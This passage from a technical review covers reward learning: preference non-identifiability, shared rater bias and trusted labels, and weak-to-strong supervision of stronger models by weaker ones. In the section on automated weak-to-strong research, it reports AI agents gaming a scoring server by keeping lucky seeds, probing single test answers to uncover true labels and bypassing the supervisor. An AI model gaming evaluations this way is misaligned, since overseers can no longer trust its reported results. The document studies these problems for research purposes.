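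The method looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, since people tend to keep the features they attend to fairly constant. To judge whether the variation is wide, it compares the demonstrations with those of simulated demonstrators who either attend to the feature or ignore it. A language model first removes features that most people wouldn't care about. The robot then names the uncertain feature, for example by saying it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. Training gives the new demonstrations more weight on that feature and less on the others. In simulations, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random.

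Merker and colleagues also had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it asked without explanation, or showed what it had learned so far, the reward worsened by 0.018 and 0.016, respectively. Most of this difference came from the weighting. Without the extra weight, demonstrations given after an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The explanations didn't reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 preferred them.

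However, people did change what they demonstrated. Nearly everyone who received an explanation said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas those who only watched the robot often misidentified the problem. The researchers chose the feature the robot named, so it was always the right one, and the study didn't test whether the method can find the right feature from real people's demonstrations.

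The method also can't detect a consistent mistake by looking for variation. If someone always carries the cup ten centimetres from the laptop because they think that's safe, the distance will hardly vary. The method will infer that the person was paying attention, and the robot won't ask about the distance.

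## What ratings and examples cannot determine, and what trusted labels add

The methods in the previous section started from an assumption about how people fall short of their goals. Noisily rational drivers choose worse routes less often, and Kim and colleagues' demonstrators stay within a stated distance of the best behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a developer can't avoid such assumptions by watching people for longer or by choosing the simplest explanation of what they do. Ratings have a similar limit, and in both cases someone has to supply information that the data don't contain.

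### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two functions. One is a reward function $R$, with values between −1 and 1. The other, the *planner* $p$, turns that reward function into behaviour, and it covers the person's skill, false beliefs and bad habits. A complete list of what the person would do in every situation is their *policy*,

$$\pi = p(R).$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume, in the observer's favor, that it already knows the whole policy and can predict every choice. The observer only has to work out how the policy splits into a planner and a reward.

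A driver who never crosses the free bridge may want to save time and money but wrongly believe that the bridge charges a toll, or she may dislike bridges and plan perfectly. She may even want to be late and poor but plan very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless.

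Observing more behavior doesn't remove the need for assumptions. If the driver crosses as soon as someone puts up a "No toll" sign, most people would conclude that she had believed there was a toll, but they would be assuming that the sign changed her beliefs and not her tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that only four tens can beat. She might call Bob's bet because she wants money and the odds suggest that he doesn't have the tens, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and his confident manner suggests that he does. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Watching her play after she glimpses Bob's cards would normally show which goal she has, but only because we already assume a lot about how people's knowledge and goals affect what they do.

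Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behavior is best. An observer can resolve some others by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. More environments don't help when the person is irrational, because their planner may go wrong in all of them.

A system could try to play safe by choosing a policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. Its *regret*, $\text{Reg}(\pi,R)$, is its shortfall from the best policy for the true reward, like the demonstrators' shortfalls in the previous section. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which holds for every policy $\pi$ when no reward function has been ruled out:

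$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi,R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi',R}\text{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

Whatever the system does, some possible goal would make its regret at least half the worst regret any policy could have. Suppose it must choose between two routes, each worth between −1 and 1. If it always takes the first, that route may be worth −1 and the other 1, for a regret of 2, the largest possible. If it flips a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other rule has a lower worst case. The bound covers every possible goal, including bizarre ones, so it isn't an estimate of the likely regret.

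Economists face a related problem when they try to work out what people value, what they expect to happen and how much they discount the future. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews proofs that choices alone can't determine all three. With ten situations and three actions, there are 30 unknown rewards. The probabilities of the three actions add up to 1 in each situation, so the choices supply only 20 independent numbers. Adding one restriction on the rewards in each situation reduces the unknowns to 20. Economists can also start from a known reward. If a serving player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, the player's choices are evidence of what they expect each action to lead to.

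### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Many explanations can fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. They show that three absurd explanations are always nearly as simple as the simplest one that fits.

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the driver |
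|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and drives by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid everything she does, and always fails |

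Suppose the simplest planner and reward that fit her behaviour need a program of 1,000,000 bits. Applying that planner to that reward produces her policy, so a program for the policy needs only a few more bits. A programmer can build each pair in the table directly from the policy, which adds only a few more. If the extra code totals 500 bits, none of the three pairs is more than 500 bits longer than the simplest explanation.

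Even an observer who rules out these three has a problem with signs. For any planner $p$, define a reversed planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged:

$$-p(-R) = p(R).$$

A nurse who wants her patients to recover and usually succeeds behaves exactly like one who wants them to suffer and usually fails. Written as a formula, the second description is only two minus signs longer, one for her goal and one for her success in pursuing it.

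### How strong the argument is

These results depend on the programming language. In a language where the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward, the true explanation would be the simplest. Switching between two languages changes every program length by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which operations such as applying a planner to a reward, or reversing both, add at most $c$ bits. They call such a language reasonable if $c$ seems low enough. Nobody has a principled definition of "reasonable", but ordinary programming languages appear to qualify, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop.

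A harder problem is that they also treat two explanations as comparable if their lengths differ by at most $c$. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of only 10 bits makes the shorter explanation 1,024 times as probable. If the true explanation were also the simplest, the prior could strongly favour it over its reversed version, but that would be a fragile basis for trusting a system. A program that minimises costs is about as short as one that maximises rewards, and an observer who read the costs as rewards would infer the opposite of every goal.

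Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones, and they give three arguments for this. One is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, an effect called *anchoring*. A full account would have to explain why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But people's behaviour is just as complicated, so any program that reproduces it must be long. For the argument to work, Armstrong and Mindermann would need to show that describing people's goals and mistakes takes more code than describing their behaviour.

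They also argue that a planner and reward contain information that the policy lacks, namely which actions are mistakes. *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* makes a similar point with a bidder who values one kind of chocolate at €40 and another at €30, but is also prone to anchoring. This is true, but extra information doesn't always need a longer program. The law of gravity is much shorter than a table of Mars's past positions, but with the planets' starting positions we can use it to calculate where Mars would go if it were heavier, which we can't do from the table.

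Their last argument is that people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality and failed. Physicists haven't finished their search for simple laws either, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide to physics.

None of this makes the simplest explanation likely to be right. A brain probably doesn't contain one reward function and one planner, so the shortest program for a person's behaviour may have many parts, and someone would have to decide which parts are goals. People disagree about that even in ordinary cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

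Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the driver who wants nothing, because her planner runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but an observer could still combine them, for example by treating the driver as indifferent on weekdays and infallible at weekends.

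### Building in what counts as a mistake

People do infer one another's goals, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, such as that a person who shivers and reaches for a coat wants to be warm. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as acting reasonably. A developer can build in such assumptions, and examples include the limits that Kim and colleagues place on demonstrators' errors and the noisily rational model.

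Recent guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the person behaves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the person's average performance approaches the best possible, it may never learn how they would rank the bad options, because they have no need to compare them. Assuming that the person is noisily rational limits the error in the inferred reward. But the paper notes that a person who fit this assumption perfectly would have to know the exact value of every action, which real people don't.

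*Anchoring vs Taste* describes a person who watches a film clip and then says how much they would pay for the bar of chocolate in it. In one version of the clip, a character spins a wheel to decide what to pay, and it lands on £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character bites into the bar, which turns out to contain nuts or not. The person offers £1 after the £0.01 spin or the bar without nuts, and £3 after the £100 spin or the bar with nuts. Almost everyone would call the effect of the wheel a bias and the effect of the nuts a taste, although the offers are the same in both versions. The post also describes an imaginary non-human agent that makes the same offers, but its internal model of the chocolate includes the spin and leaves out the nuts. For that agent, the effect of the wheel is a preference and the effect of the nuts is a bias. *Three anchorings* adds a case between the two in which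 it is debatable whether the difference in price is a bias.

Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes two ways labelling such cases might turn out. In the optimistic scenario, a developer labels a few examples, such as "this instance of anchoring is a bias". The system forms rough categories of preference, belief and bias, and can then learn much more from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. Without the labels, those texts would only be more behaviour to explain. A system that assumed everyone was perfectly rational could treat a psychologist's paper on bias as something the psychologist wrote to get an effect, like a dishonest politician's speech.

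In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong points out that anchoring is more like a taste than like hindsight bias, and that moral feelings about purity reuse part of disgust. The system would learn categories that fit the labelled cases but fail on others. Reading more wouldn't help, because the system needs a working idea of preference to interpret what it reads. Greater intelligence wouldn't help either if the categories are poorly defined.

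In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone who orders cake every day but approves of a friend who orders fruit may prefer fruit and have a weakness for cake. The comparison is useful when a bias affects actions more than approval, but it can't reveal a bias that affects both equally. Treating approval as closer to the person's real preference is also another normative assumption.

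If several goals still fit after the developer has added every assumption they trust, the system can act cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever does best under the least favourable of the remaining reward functions. In the bridge example, crossing is worth 0.60 more than the long way round if the driver is mistaken about the toll, and 0.90 less if she truly dislikes bridges. The cautious choice is to keep avoiding the bridge. The most she can lose this way is 0.60, which happens if she was mistaken and the system repeats her mistake.

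### The same limit for ratings

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show how little ratings can reveal about errors that raters share. They call any person or model that provides labels a *supervisor*, and the model that trains on the labels a *student*. If the true quality of an answer is $f$, supervisor $j$ gives it the rating $g_j = f + e_j$, where $e_j$ is the error. Now add any amount $h$ to the truth and subtract it from every supervisor's error:

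$$g_j = f + e_j = (f + h) + (e_j - h).$$

The ratings don't change. Unlike the constant bias $b$ in the first section, $h$ can be different for every answer. Suppose three nurses score answers from 0 to 100. In World 1, they all overrate confident answers by ten points. In World 2, they don't overrate them, and confident answers are ten points better than in World 1.

| Answer | Nurses' ratings | Truth in World 1 | Errors in World 1 | Truth in World 2 | Errors in World 2 |
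|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 68, 70, 72 | 60 | +8, +10, +12 | 70 | −2, 0, +2 |
| Cautious | 63, 65, 67 | 65 | −2, 0, +2 | 65 | −2, 0, +2 |

The cautious answer is better in World 1 and the confident one is better in World 2. The nurses disagree by the same amounts in both, because subtracting one nurse's rating from another's cancels anything the ratings have in common. As with $b$, we couldn't tell which world is real by adding more nurses of the same kind or training more models on their ratings. The problem is a bias that favours one kind of answer, since overrating every answer by ten points would not have changed the ranking.

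### Identical data, different best choices

Li and Cai also show that the missing information can affect a practical decision. A company has two raters and wants to know how much weight to give each when training a student. In this version of their example, answers are confident or cautious and long or short, and the patient is older or younger. All combinations are equally common. The student is given the answer but not the patient's age.

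| | Confident | Long | Older patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Rater 2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Truth in World 1 | +0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Truth in World 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

Each number is the effect on an answer's score, and the opposite feature has the opposite effect. For example, Rater 1 adds 2 points for a confident answer and takes off 2 for a cautious one. Each rater gives the same ratings in both worlds.

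A student that learns from Rater 1 picks up the effects of confidence and length but not of age. In World 1, Rater 1's average squared error is 1.5² + 1², or 3.25, and the student's is 4.25, because it misses the effect of age. In World 2, Rater 1's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, because Rater 1 was wrong about age and the student couldn't copy that mistake. So the student is less accurate than Rater 1 in World 1 and more accurate in World 2. Any method that uses only the ratings to judge whether the student is more accurate must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

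The best weight for Rater 1 also differs, at 5/8 in World 1 and 3/8 in World 2, and the student's error with the best weights is 2 in both worlds. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both, only 0.25 more than the best weights, and no method without trusted labels can guarantee a lower expected error in both worlds. If the company trained on Rater 1 alone, the error in World 2 would be higher than with equal weights.

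### Why the most accurate rater may not be the best teacher

A student can't copy errors that depend on things it can't represent. For the simplest kind of student that Li and Cai study, which finds the closest fit to the labels that it can represent, a supervisor's average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\text{supervisor's error} = \text{learnable part} + \text{unlearnable part}.$$

The student replaces the unlearnable part with $A$, the error it would have even with perfect labels:

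$$\text{student's error} = \text{learnable part} + A.$$

In Li and Cai's numerical example, $A$ is 2 and the supervisors' average error is 5 in both cases.

| Supervisors' errors | Learnable part | Unlearnable part | Supervisors' error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly unlearnable | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Mostly learnable | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

For example, two nurses might be equally accurate, but one's scores vary with how tired she is, while the other's rise with how confident an answer sounds. A student that sees only the answers can learn the second nurse's bias but not the effect of the first nurse's tiredness, so the first would make the better teacher.

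Weighting supervisors by their own accuracy can therefore work badly. Li and Cai prove that it can make the student's error above $A$ any number of times larger than the best weights would. This happens when the company gives almost no weight to a supervisor whose large errors the student would have filtered out. In the cases they construct, the ratio grows because the best achievable error above $A$ shrinks towards zero, while the loss itself stays limited. In one of their simulations, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was only 0.34 when errors were structured, compared with 0.70 when errors had no particular pattern. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy and value to the student diverge in practice.

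### How many trusted labels a company needs

Trusted labels can distinguish worlds that ratings can't. If the two worlds in the two-rater example were the only possibilities, one trusted label would be enough, because every answer's true score differs between them. But the truth could take many other forms, and Li and Cai work out how many labels different decisions require.

To choose weights for $m$ supervisors, a company needs to know the truth only along the directions in which the resulting students differ. Let $d$ be the number of those directions, which is at most $m - 1$. With $n$ randomly chosen trusted labels, the expected extra error from imperfect weights is at most

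$$\frac{v^2 d}{n},$$

where $v^2$ is a limit on the average squared gap between the trusted labels and the company's prior guess at the truth. In the example, there are two raters, so $d$ is 1. If the prior guess is 0 for every answer and the trusted labels contain no noise, $v^2$ is 2.25. Ten labels limit the expected extra error to 0.225, already slightly below the 0.25 that equal weights cost, and 100 labels limit it to about 0.02. The student may be a huge model with millions of internal features, but their number doesn't enter the formula.

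To decide whether training on a particular mixture of ratings will help, the company needs enough labels to detect the improvement. Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many labels. Testing many mixtures doesn't necessarily require many more labels. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 labels were enough to get every verdict right 90% of the time, whether there were 2 questions or 256, if the questions were duplicates. When the questions were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 questions to 749 for 256.

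Assumptions about the supervisors can replace some of the labels. If there are at least three supervisors, and each one's errors are unrelated to what students learn from the others, the company needs to estimate only one more number before it can choose the weights. This assumption about errors resembles Dawid and Skene's assumption that raters err independently, and ratings alone can't confirm either one.

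Random sampling can miss rare cases. If 1% of answers concern drug interactions, fifty random labels will miss them all about 60% of the time, and even 300 will do so 5% of the time. A company that worries about drug interactions should set aside some labels for them. Labels on answers that all candidate students score alike don't help the company choose between those students. To find errors its raters share, though, it must also check answers on which they agree.

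With enough trusted labels, the company may no longer need the ratings. Li and Cai estimate that the advantage of combining the two ends at roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\sigma^2\,(d_{\text{eff}} - d)}{R},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the trusted labels, $d_{\text{eff}}$ measures how complicated the truth is for the student to learn, and $R$ is the avoidable error that remains under the best possible weights. If these are 1, 100 and 0.1, and $d$ is 2, the advantage ends at about 980 labels. The company can't observe $R$, so it can use this only as a rough guide.

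These figures apply to average squared error and to students whose predictions are a linear function of their labels, such as a simple final layer on top of a fixed network. The supervisors must all teach the same kind of student with the same settings. The figures apply only approximately to ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the whole network, and reward models trained on comparisons use a different measure of error. All of Li and Cai's experiments used synthetic data. The argument about adding $h$ to the truth holds for any student, because it depends only on the ratings staying the same.

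### Estimating a shared bias

Suppose the company wants to know whether its chatbot should answer medical questions confidently or cautiously. Its nurses have rated 1,000 answers from 0 to 100, with an average of 70 for confident answers and 65 for cautious ones. The company picks 25 answers of each style at random, and specialists give each answer a trusted score.

For each of these answers, the company subtracts the trusted score from the nurses' average rating. The gap averages 10 points for the confident answers and 1 point for the cautious ones, with a standard deviation of 12 in both groups. The margin of error on one average, at the usual 95% level, is

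$$1.96 \times \frac{12}{\sqrt{25}} \approx 4.7.$$

The nurses therefore overrate confident answers by 10 points, give or take 4.7, and there is no clear sign that they overrate cautious ones. Subtracting the two biases from the average ratings gives a true quality of about 60 for confident answers and 64 for cautious ones, so the order reverses. But the margin on the difference between the two styles is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 6.7 points, so the 4-point lead for cautious answers doesn't settle which style is better.

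| Trusted labels for each style | Margin on one style's bias | Margin on the difference between styles |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

With 100 labels for each style and the same averages, the advantage of cautious answers would be 4 points, give or take 3.3, and the company could be fairly confident about it.

The nurses' ratings are useful despite the bias. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 20, 25 trusted labels for each style would, without the ratings, estimate the difference between styles with a margin of error of about 11 points. Using the labels to correct the ratings reduces the margin to 6.7 points, because the gaps between ratings and labels vary less than the scores. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*, and Li and Cai use a version of it.

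The correction applies to averages, so the company can't use it to work out how far the nurses have misjudged any single answer. It also corrects only for the feature the company chose to examine. If the nurses also overlook missing warnings about kidney disease, that error becomes part of the average gap for each style, and the corrected scores will still be too high for answers that lack the warning.

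The trusted labels can also be wrong. If the specialists overrate confident answers by 3 points, the nurses' true bias is 13, but the company will correct for only 10. The true average for confident answers would then be 57, and more labels from the same specialists would not reveal the error. The company could look for it by checking some answers another way, such as by following up with patients who acted on them.

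## Training a model on labels from a weaker supervisor

AI systems now outperform many of the people who rate them. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, for example, an AI system with a search engine checked facts more accurately than a majority vote of crowd workers. Such a system, if trained on the workers' labels, might learn to check facts well or to repeat the workers' mistakes. *Weak-to-strong training* means training a more capable student on labels from a less capable supervisor. Researchers call it *weak-to-strong generalisation* when the student outperforms the supervisor.

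### The experiment and its measure

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying this problem with a small model in place of the human raters. Their experiment had three steps.

1. Train a small model on true labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels, to find out how well it can do with perfect supervision.

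They summarised the result as the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and a copy of the student trained on true labels 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

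Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, the PGR was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors. For predicting which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. This last result was discouraging because reward models for RLHF do the same task.

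PGR can make a method look good when the larger model could already do the task. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, report a test in which a small model answered 43.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly. A larger model scored 73.8% before any training, 74.7% after training on the small model's answers, and 81.2% after training on correct answers. The PGR is 0.83, but it would have been 0.81 with no training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the larger model's score before training. By that measure, training on the small model's answers produced 12% of the gain from training on correct ones.

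### Why a student can beat its supervisor

Training rewards the student for agreeing with its supervisor, even when the supervisor is wrong. But Li and Cai point out that a student can't copy mistakes it can't represent. Suppose a small supervisor model scores patients' messages for urgency from 0 to 10, and a large student model trains on those scores. Because of odd spellings, the supervisor scores half of the messages 2 points too high and the other half 2 points too low. The student has learned to ignore spelling, so it can't copy these errors. The supervisor also overrates every serious message by 1 point, and the student can learn to do the same.

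| Message | True urgency | Supervisor's scores | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 3 | 1 or 5 | 3 |
| Serious | 7 | 6 or 10 | 8 |

The student can't predict which messages the supervisor will score too high, so it learns the average score for each kind of message. If the two kinds are equally common, the supervisor's average squared error is 4.5 and the student's is 0.5. The average squared difference between their scores, called the *misfit*, is 4, which is also how much lower the student's error is than the supervisor's.

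Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version for squared error:

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}.$$

In the proof, training finds the function closest to the supervisor's labels among all those the student can learn. The proof assumes that these functions form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set, and that the set includes the truth. The supervisor, the student and the truth then form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. The set is convex when training changes only a network's last linear layer.

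A company can measure the misfit without any true labels. In the example, if it assumed that the student can represent the truth, it would learn that the student's error is at least 4 lower than the supervisor's, but not that the student still overrates serious messages. When Charikar and colleagues instead had the weaker model learn from the stronger one, the misfit matched the accuracy that the student had lost. A large misfit can therefore mean that the student has dropped either the supervisor's errors or the supervisor's knowledge.

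Charikar and colleagues also tested the result on predicting molecular properties, and the improvement closely followed the misfit. They then tried choosing the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit was smallest. This picked the best student on two of three datasets, but on the third it picked one with an error of 5.0 when the best had 3.8. The conditions of the theorem held only roughly, and for some students the formula gave a negative limit on the error, although error can't be negative. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

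### When the student copies the errors

In a simple experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues compared errors that a student model can learn with errors it can't. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce all the supervisor's errors and was barely more accurate. When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

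They also tried making the supervisor trivially easy to imitate by adding a sentence to each question that gave its verdict. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Students also picked up errors on the longest questions much faster than a small model's natural errors.

Training on more of a weak supervisor's labels can make the student copy more of its errors. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.15 on the language questions, but finding that point requires true labels. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) similarly concludes, in theory, that the student's performance approaches the supervisor's unless something constrains the training.

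Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a shortage of labels can be enough of a constraint for a student to beat its supervisor. In their first model, both are linear regressions with the same features and the same training rule. When there are fewer labels than features, many solutions fit the labels perfectly, and the student takes the one with the smallest weights. That solution keeps only part of what the supervisor learned. The student beats the supervisor only with an intermediate number of labels, because with too few it loses too much of the true pattern, and with too many it also learns the supervisor's noise.

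In Zeinalpour and Najafi's second model, the student has more features than the supervisor. The scarcer of the two, labels or features, is what they call the active bottleneck. It determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out, while adding more of the other only reduces the noise in the student's estimates. These models are linear, but the paper cites a large 2025 study of language models in which adding labels from a weaker supervisor eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

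Burns and colleagues' own remedy was to let the student trust itself more. Their *confidence loss* trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label $f_w$ and the student's own current verdict $\hat f$, rounded to 0 or 1:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\, f_w + \alpha\, \hat f.$$

If the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right, the student predicts that it is right, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 0.65, so training now favours the student's prediction. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the typical PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. But if the student is confidently wrong, the method will make it more confident in its wrong answer.

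In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) replace the supervisor's label with the student's own answer only when the student is likely to be right. They train the student on other datasets with known answers to predict whether it will get a question right, and replace the label if the predicted chance is at least 80%. Otherwise they keep the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows the PGR for a 14-billion-parameter student supervised by GPT-2.

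| Training method | Science questions (SciQ) | Reading comprehension (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's labels | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| Selective labels | 0.65 | 0.15 |

### Methods found by AI agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving the problem to AI agents at Anthropic. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The researchers built three datasets, in which the models had to judge which of two chat answers people preferred, whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and whether code was correct. Each dataset had one test set similar to the training data and another that differed from it.

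Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same data for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They reached a PGR of 0.97, so the student did almost as well as one trained on true labels. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent began with a different vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress.

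One of their methods, EM Posterior, had a PGR of 0.78. It estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong, much as Dawid and Skene's method does for human raters, but it uses the untrained student in place of the other raters.

1. Ask the untrained student which of two answers is better, using several differently worded prompts and both orders of the answers. Its average leaning gives a first estimate of the probability that A is better.
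2. Describe each pair by four features: the supervisor's confidence, the student's average leaning, how much that leaning varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. Estimate two error rates from these features. One is the chance that the supervisor picks A when A is better, and the other is the chance that it picks A when B is better. Each is a logistic function of the features, so both can differ from pair to pair. The method chooses the functions that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable, averaging over the two possible truths.
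4. Combine the supervisor's label with the student's first estimate, using Bayes's rule.
5. Train the student on the resulting probabilities, then use its improved predictions to estimate the error rates again. Repeat this once.

Suppose the untrained student gives A a 70% chance of being better, and the supervisor picks B. The table shows how the result depends on the supervisor's reliability on similar pairs.

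| Supervisor on such pairs | Picks A when A is better | Picks A when B is better | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 10% | 21% |
| Mediocre | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 70% |

The method can correct errors that the two models make separately, but it reinforces errors they share. If both favour long answers, and A is long but worse, the mediocre supervisor will probably pick A. The calculation then raises A's probability from 70% to 82%.

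Another of the agents' methods, Overlap Density, had a PGR of 0.75. It keeps half of the supervisor's labels, prioritising those that a simple classifier can predict from the student's internal representation of the example and those that match the labels of similar examples. It also prioritises examples that have many close neighbours and on which the supervisor was moderately sure. This filtering removes erratic mistakes, but a consistent bias towards long answers would probably survive, because it is easy to predict and similar examples would share it.

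### Whether the methods would work without true labels

The agents never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back the PGR. A company with a real weak-to-strong problem has no such server. If it had enough true labels to score hundreds of attempts, it could train on them instead.

The agents also exploited the server. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the PGR rose, which revealed the true label. On the maths data, one agent ignored the supervisor and chose each problem's most common answer. On the code data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which announced the results, says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

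Lucky seeds probably can't explain most of the improvement. Suppose the test had 2,000 questions and the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 20 percentage points. Chance would typically shift the PGR by about 0.05, and the luckiest of 100 equally good attempts would score about 0.12 above its true PGR. The rise from 0.23 to 0.97 is much larger. The agents may also have found methods that suit these two models and this dataset in particular, which is harder to rule out.

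Wen and colleagues tested this by applying two of the methods to the maths and code data, changing only their settings. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the best result from the human-tuned methods. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's judgements, which were much less accurate for code.

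Wen and colleagues also tried EM Posterior on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own data on which chat answers people found more helpful. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They blame the first step, because the untrained model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. The method can't work without those preferences. Suppose the model gave every answer a 50% chance of being better. A supervisor who picks A 60% of the time when A is better and 30% of the time when B is better would pick A 45% of the time overall. So would a supervisor with rates of 80% and 10%, so the labels couldn't show which of the two the company had. The researchers had asked the model only for a one-letter answer, and think that letting it reason first might help.

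A developer could still use the agents' approach by searching for methods on tasks with known answers and then applying the best ones where answers are unavailable. The maths result suggests that this can work, but the code result and the production trial show that a method that succeeds on one task may fail on another. Searching across many tasks at once, as Anthropic recommends, would give better evidence, but still only from tasks that someone can check.

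### Learning when to trust the supervisor

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also discard doubtful labels, but they identify them from the supervisor's internal activity, which can indicate that an answer is wrong even when it sounds confident. They train a small network, called a *neural trust function*, to estimate the probability that an answer is right from the activity in the supervisor's last layer at the end of the answer. Training this network requires questions with known answers, but they can come from a different dataset. For general knowledge, the researchers trained it on one collection of multiple-choice questions and applied it to five others. About 98% of the labels it kept were right.

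The table gives the students' accuracy in three of their tests. Every method used the same number of training examples.

| Task and student | Untrained | Random sample of supervisor's labels | Trusted by the network | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition maths, Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
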